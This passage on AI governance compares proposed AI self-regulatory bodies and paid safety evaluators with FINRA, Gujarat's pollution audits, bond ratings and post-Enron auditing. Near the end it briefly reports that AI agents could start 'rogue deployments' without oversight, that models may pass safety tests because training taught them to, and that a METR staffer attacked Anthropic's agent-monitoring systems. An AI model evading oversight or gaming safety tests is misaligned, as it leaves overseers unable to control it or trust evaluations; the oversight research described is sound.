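But if a government investigation cost $40, the same increase would cost over $8 and save less than $6. The government would stay out, and the SRO could keep investigating only half of all sales. The threat of government intervention works only if the government is good enough at investigating to make intervening worthwhile.

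An experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* supported the model's predictions. But in the model, the government responds to how strict the SRO actually is. The SEC did not learn what the NASD had ignored until two outsiders had published a study and SEC staff had obtained the tapes. In theoretical models, van Koten notes, SROs also have a reason to cover up the violations they find.

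Customers can punish an agent for a bad result by taking their business elsewhere. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) also show, in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, that an SRO's investigations can partly replace this punishment, which may leave the agents better off and the customers worse off. An AI developer might similarly use an industry body's approval to reassure customers who would otherwise demand stronger evidence of safety.

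### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2026 proposals

The AI industry already has a shared safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund and run it. It publishes advice on testing and managing risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It is closer to a trade association than to FINRA, because its founders did not give it power to inspect or fine members or to stop a release.

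Several stronger proposals appeared in 2026. Thomas suggested a supervised SRO in April, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that would vet leading models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*).

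| Body | Who pays | Who governs | Agency above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | 12 public and 10 industry governors | SEC |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | The AI industry | Independent technical experts would review models | Federal government, agency not named |
| Bessent's proposal | Unclear | Unclear | SEC |
| Thomas's proposal | Providers of computing power | Independent majority of two or three | A new supervisor built from the government's AI testing centre |

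Hassabis's proposal appealed to people who rarely agree. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation, Fortune (2026) reported. Their approval is not strong evidence that the body would be strict, since Altman and Musk run companies it would regulate. They may also have wanted a predictable process after the government's sudden restrictions in June. The White House Accord, which companies signed that September, relied instead on voluntary commitments and outside auditors.

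### Arguments for and against an AI SRO

Supporters argue that the government is too slow and cannot pay for the expertise it needs. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn that much, but an SRO could pay it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the most serious risks, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

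Thomas also thinks an SRO could be more independent of the president than an agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of agencies such as the SEC at will. Under Thomas's plan, only the SRO's own board could remove its members. This would help protect against the kind of pressure in the ChemCo story, although the president could still influence the agency that approved the SRO's rules.

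An industry-wide body also has an advantage over a single developer. In the invented example of the delayed model, a body that represented all the developers equally would ignore the business that went to rivals and count only the remaining $1 billion of the loss. If it counted harm to the public in full, it would make the same choice as society. Even if it ignored the public, it would want the delay once the chance of an accident exceeded 2%, while a sole owner who also ignored the public would want it only above 20%. This works only if the rivals who gain the business are members, and a Chinese developer would not be.

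Thomas expects competition to help with enforcement too, because each developer will want the SRO to examine its rivals closely. The NASD's record only partly supports this. Its dealers competed, but they all profited from wide spreads, and they steered the NASD toward smaller firms that threatened those profits. The large AI developers might similarly write rules that cost them little but are expensive for start-ups. Companies that offer products based on openly available models would be especially vulnerable to such rules, because Thomas's plan would make them follow the supervisor's rules without any say in the SRO.

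Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, 2026). The free-market Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that an AI body that starts out private may end up as an extension of the government. Congress expanded the SEC's power over SROs in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps, and the SEC has gradually gained control over their rules and decisions. Cato thinks some of this was justified, since FINRA can shut a firm out of the market.

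The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds. The government may not hand regulatory power to a private body without keeping control over how that body uses it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI SRO that could ban a model on its own would probably face the same challenge, so it would need a supervisor for legal as well as practical reasons.

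### No SEC above the AI developers

No American agency has the powers over AI developers that the SEC has over brokers. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules, demand its records and punish it for failing to enforce them. Even with these powers, the SEC's report came six years after the NASD's 1990 meeting. The government can block an AI model through export controls, as it did in June 2026, but export controls are a crude substitute for regularly checking how well an industry body does its job.

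Bessent's plan would make the SEC responsible for AI, but that would not by itself create a credible threat of government investigation. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government's AI testing centre has more of the right skills, but its annual budget would pay for only ten engineers at $1 million each. In DeMarzo and colleagues' terms, a government investigation would be expensive and of uncertain quality, so an AI SRO would have little reason to fear one.

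There are also far fewer AI developers than brokerage firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and few of them could seriously damage its budget by resisting its fees. An AI SRO might depend on half a dozen companies. Thomas would reduce that dependence by charging the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest providers, so some of the money would still come from companies the SRO regulated.

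Dealers and specialists could also repay much of the money investors had lost, whereas a developer might be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model. Two professors with no legal powers could expose the Nasdaq dealers because the quotes were on record, but AI developers keep many of their test results private. Unless Congress required an AI SRO to publish enough of those results for outsiders to check its work, people might not discover that it was too lenient until a model had caused serious damage.

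## Auditors, rating agencies and AI evaluators paid by those they judge

An outside auditor may get much of its income from a single company that it judges, whereas a self-regulatory organization can rarely be harmed much by one angry member. The auditor's position is called fee dependence. Evaluators who take no payment are in a similar position if they need the company's continued permission to examine its systems. The strongest evidence on how much fee dependence matters comes from factories in western India.

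### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Under the normal system, each factory chooses its own auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. The auditor measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator, which can order a factory to close.

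Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They picked 233 of them at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

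- a random draw decided which auditor each factory got;
- a central fund paid the auditor;
- the fee was fixed, and high enough to cover the cost of a thorough audit;
- other engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

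Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a standard.

The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a factory and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

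Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on factories the draw assigned them than on factories that hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest or more skilful auditors.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because all 233 factories got the whole package. The back-checks might have been enough on their own, even if factories had kept choosing and paying their auditors. The higher fee might have mattered because the usual price was often too low to pay for proper measurements. Perhaps no single change would have worked without the others. Copying only the central fund, or only the back-checks, might therefore not produce the same result.

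Honest reports also had to reach someone with the power to act on them. In a related experiment, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues arranged for Gujarat's regulator to inspect some factories more often. The extra inspections had little effect on average pollution, partly because the regulator seldom punished anyone except the worst offenders.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

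Credit rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. They used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies rated many of the same corporate bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once issuers were paying both agencies, the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the expected fee was larger or the issuer's credit was weaker, which the researchers treated as signs that it had more reason to please the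 issuer.

A change in the economy probably did not cause the rise, since it should have affected Moody's ratings too. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, and the study does not test which set of ratings predicted defaults better. The link between the rise and the size of the fee is harder to explain without a conflict of interest.

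*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares AI developers with the banks that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. A bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its security to another. Similarly, an AI developer can look for an evaluator whose methods or temperament it prefers before any test begins.

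### The rules after Enron

Public companies in the United States have long paid their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001 after admitting that its accounts were false, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year.

Companies still pay for their audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but their managers no longer choose the auditor. A committee of directors with no other financial ties to the company hires the auditor, sets the fee and can dismiss the firm. The auditor may not keep the company's books or sell it certain other services, such as designing its financial systems. The partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. If a member of the audit team leaves to become the client's chief executive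 or finance chief, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. SEC rules already barred the people on an audit from owning the client's shares before the act passed.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each large firm's audits. Public companies and brokers must pay the fees that fund it, so auditors can't cut off its funding.

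These inspections are a kind of back-check, and they offer a rough test of whether back-checks work without a central fund. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ from the others in ways that affect audits, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. But it suggests that checking the auditor's work helps even when the client pays the auditor.

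### METR at Anthropic

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the PCAOB yet, and its rules come mostly from contracts between developers and evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, has the deepest access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

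Anthropic does not pay METR, which is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. This second rule excludes many likely donors, because many of those employees are rich and interested in AI safety. METR can apparently afford to turn them away. Its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months.

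METR uses the companies' models for free in its research, engineering and evaluations, and describes this free use as significant. Anthropic also supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Losing the free models would be expensive. METR could probably pay for some of what it uses, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal records.

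Anthropic can end that access. A month before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) objected in the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and they can call on an agency with legal powers if they find something wrong.

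Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would have to step aside. Such ties, though not a financial stake, are likely to cause the kind of bias that affected the agents paid a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' experiment. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

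### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic can require METR to redact confidential information. METR's first large report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

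Anthropic explained the cuts by saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading lab speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals, and faster rivals might make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to keep the same facts secret, and outsiders cannot tell which reason was behind each cut.

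METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the cut material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is much better than giving them a report that looks complete. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

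In Gujarat, the auditors' readings went to a regulator that could act on them, whereas nobody with the power to restrain Anthropic is entitled to see METR's full evidence.

### Accenture's contract

Anthropic does pay its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. It announced the arrangement in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and the team will try to make models misbehave and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

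Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that money from a shared pool or a government would be better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying because neither source exists yet. She also points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture's business with Claude is probably a bigger conflict of interest than its fee. It advises companies on using AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint group with Anthropic to help large businesses adopt Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could upset those customers as well as Anthropic. SEC rules bar financial auditors from most direct business relationships with a client, except buying its products as an ordinary customer. A joint sales effort would be hard to fit within that exception.

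In its October announcement, Anthropic set the standard that evaluators should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not obviously meet the financial part. METR meets it, but depends on Anthropic operationally because it works in the company's offices and on its equipment.

### OpenAI's assessors and the White House Accord

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when a report concerns a model about to be released, because a warning that arrives after the release cannot inform the decision to release it.

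The assessors differ on whether to take money from the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in more established industries. A good reason to allow this is that evaluators who can never charge the companies need generous donors to survive, and donors may lose interest or have their own views about which risks deserve attention.

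Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of AI models, has a different possible conflict of interest because its investors in 2025 included Anthropic. The investment was only about $1 million, so it is unlikely to affect Goodfire's work. A larger investment from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, might tempt Goodfire to judge OpenAI too harshly.

The table compares the terms for METR and Accenture with older arrangements.

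| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can end the arrangement | Control over the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory | None formally, but the factory could hire someone else |
| Gujarat, new system | Central fund | Random draw | Not the factory | None; other engineers repeated some measurements |
| US financial audit | Company | Independent directors | Independent directors | Auditor decides its opinion; PCAOB inspects some audits |
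| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic or METR | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | OpenAI or METR | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Accenture | Narrower right to publish than METR's |

The White House Accord extends outside auditing to more developers. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, so it may count its existing evaluators toward the pledge.

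The Accord's commitments are voluntary, and companies that hire their own auditors are in much the same position as factories under Gujarat's old system. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company may choose its auditor before the standards for checking those controls are settled.

Scarcity might protect auditors' independence for a while. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely linked to the labs' own staff. If six large companies are competing for a few experienced teams, a team that loses one client can quickly find another, so it has less reason to be lenient. That advantage will shrink as consulting firms enter the business.

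### Proposals for stakes and fees

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. It also calls for standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. On payment, the paper says only that the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they judge.

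AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators by Conrad Stosz and colleagues (2025), has a firmer rule on shares. Anyone who directly owns shares in a developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should take no part in evaluating it. METR lists the standard on its *Careers* page among those it contributed to.

*Key Institutional Considerations* adopts the same rule and goes much further on fees. It proposes banning evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeat evaluations.

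The Gujarat result gives the most support to the last of these plans, which includes a central fund and back-checks and takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The plan's administrator would match evaluators to jobs by expertise, whereas the Gujarat experiment used a random draw. Developers could lobby an administrator to choose a lenient evaluator, which a random draw would prevent. But with few qualified evaluators, a fully random draw might assign a specialist in biological weapons to test a model's hacking ability. The administrator could reduce both problems by drawing at random from the two or three teams qualified for each job.

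A ban on owning shares would not have fixed Gujarat's old system, because factories offered their auditors repeat contracts, not shares. Such a ban is still worth having for AI, where personal holdings can be very valuable. Disclosure alone looks weaker than a ban. In the experiment with jars of coins, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave worse advice. In Gujarat, the regulator already knew that factories paid their auditors, but this did not keep the reports honest. Waiting periods address the hope of a future job, which the Gujarat experiment did not test.

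Both of the longer proposals come partly from people who work for evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and *Key Institutional Considerations* comes from people who run evaluation organisations. Compulsory auditing would bring such organisations more work. That interest does not make their arguments wrong, but someone without it should probably set the fees.

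A compulsory fund needs a law. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and they cannot take a rejected drug to a more lenient agency. No law yet creates a similar arrangement for AI. Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of the leading AI companies. The most important question about the law may be whether this rules out auditors who depend on the developer's fees for their income. California will certify evaluators but does not require developers to use them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require audits every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses, which would add to the conflict of interest the department already has as a shareholder in Intel.

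In the meantime, developers could pay evaluators through irrevocable trusts. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on removing posts, through such a trust, which began with $130 million for six years. The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust, but Meta cannot take back money it has already given. Anthropic could put several years of evaluators' fees into a similar trust and let the trustees choose whom to pay.

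### Back-checks without an agreed measurement

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same smoke with the same kind of instrument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, warns that research on whether humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods of this kind. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

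Two competent evaluators can disagree about such a risk without either being lenient. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would therefore be a bad idea here, because back-checking evaluators' conclusions could punish honest disagreement, and paying them to agree with each other would encourage them to copy the usual view.

A second team can recheck other parts of an evaluation, much as it could recheck a smoke measurement. It can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, see whether a safeguard still blocks the requests that the first team reported, or check whether a company followed the procedure it had promised. METR has done this type of work on companies' own monitoring. In 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at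 OpenAI.

Repeating an evaluation also requires access to the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that the body supervising evaluators receive every report in full, while the public gets a shorter statement. That body could then check METR's reasoning about Anthropic without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

### Reputation as a restraint

Defenders of company-paid auditing reply that an auditor's approval is worth buying only if people believe it, so a firm with many clients would be foolish to ruin its reputation to please one of them. The $52 million Enron paid Arthur Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen lost nearly all its clients after the scandal.

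There is good evidence that reputation matters. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied more than a thousand American companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a company were no less willing to warn that it might fail. The researchers thought fear of lawsuits and of a damaged reputation outweighed the fees. In Germany, a client of the accounting firm KPMG turned out to have invented most of its sales. Joseph Weber, Michael Willenborg and Jieying Zhang (2008) found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients then fell by about 3%, so investors evidently cared about the auditor's reputation.

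S&P was already famous when it raised its ratings in the 1970s, so reputation may not be enough to keep ratings strict. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, S&P and Moody's issued higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Competition gave issuers more choice and probably made protecting a reputation less profitable. Quickly increasing the number of AI evaluators could have a similar effect if developers continue to choose among them.

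In a hypothetical case, an evaluator expects to earn $15 million from a developer over the next five years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. Reporting honestly would therefore cost it an expected $3 million. If it were caught writing a lenient report, it would lose $50 million of other business. Leniency is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below 6%. If back-checks raised that chance to 20%, leniency would cost an expected $10 million and honesty would be the better choice. If a central fund guaranteed the evaluator's income, honesty would cost it nothing, and even a small chance of discovery would make it the better choice.

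If an auditor wrongly calls a company healthy, the company's bankruptcy may expose the mistake within a year. An AI evaluator who understates a small chance of catastrophe will usually look right, because the catastrophe usually won't happen. If it does, the evaluator can say that the methods were uncertain, which Cotra's account of the science suggests would often be true. When the evidence is confidential, others are even less likely to discover the error. Reputation should therefore restrain evaluators best on matters that others can test soon, such as whether a safeguard works.

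METR's record somewhat supports the argument from reputation, though METR's reputation brings it donations and access instead of fees. Its review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission or oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanked the four companies for allowing more access and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. Anthropic and OpenAI invited METR back on closer terms later that year, so METR did not lose its access to them over an uncomfortable finding.

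However, that finding applied to four companies and did not stop any of them from releasing a product. METR has not yet published a report that made one developer withdraw a profitable model while its rivals kept selling theirs. A developer facing such a report could still end METR's access, and METR would then need another way to find out whether the developer had fixed the problem.
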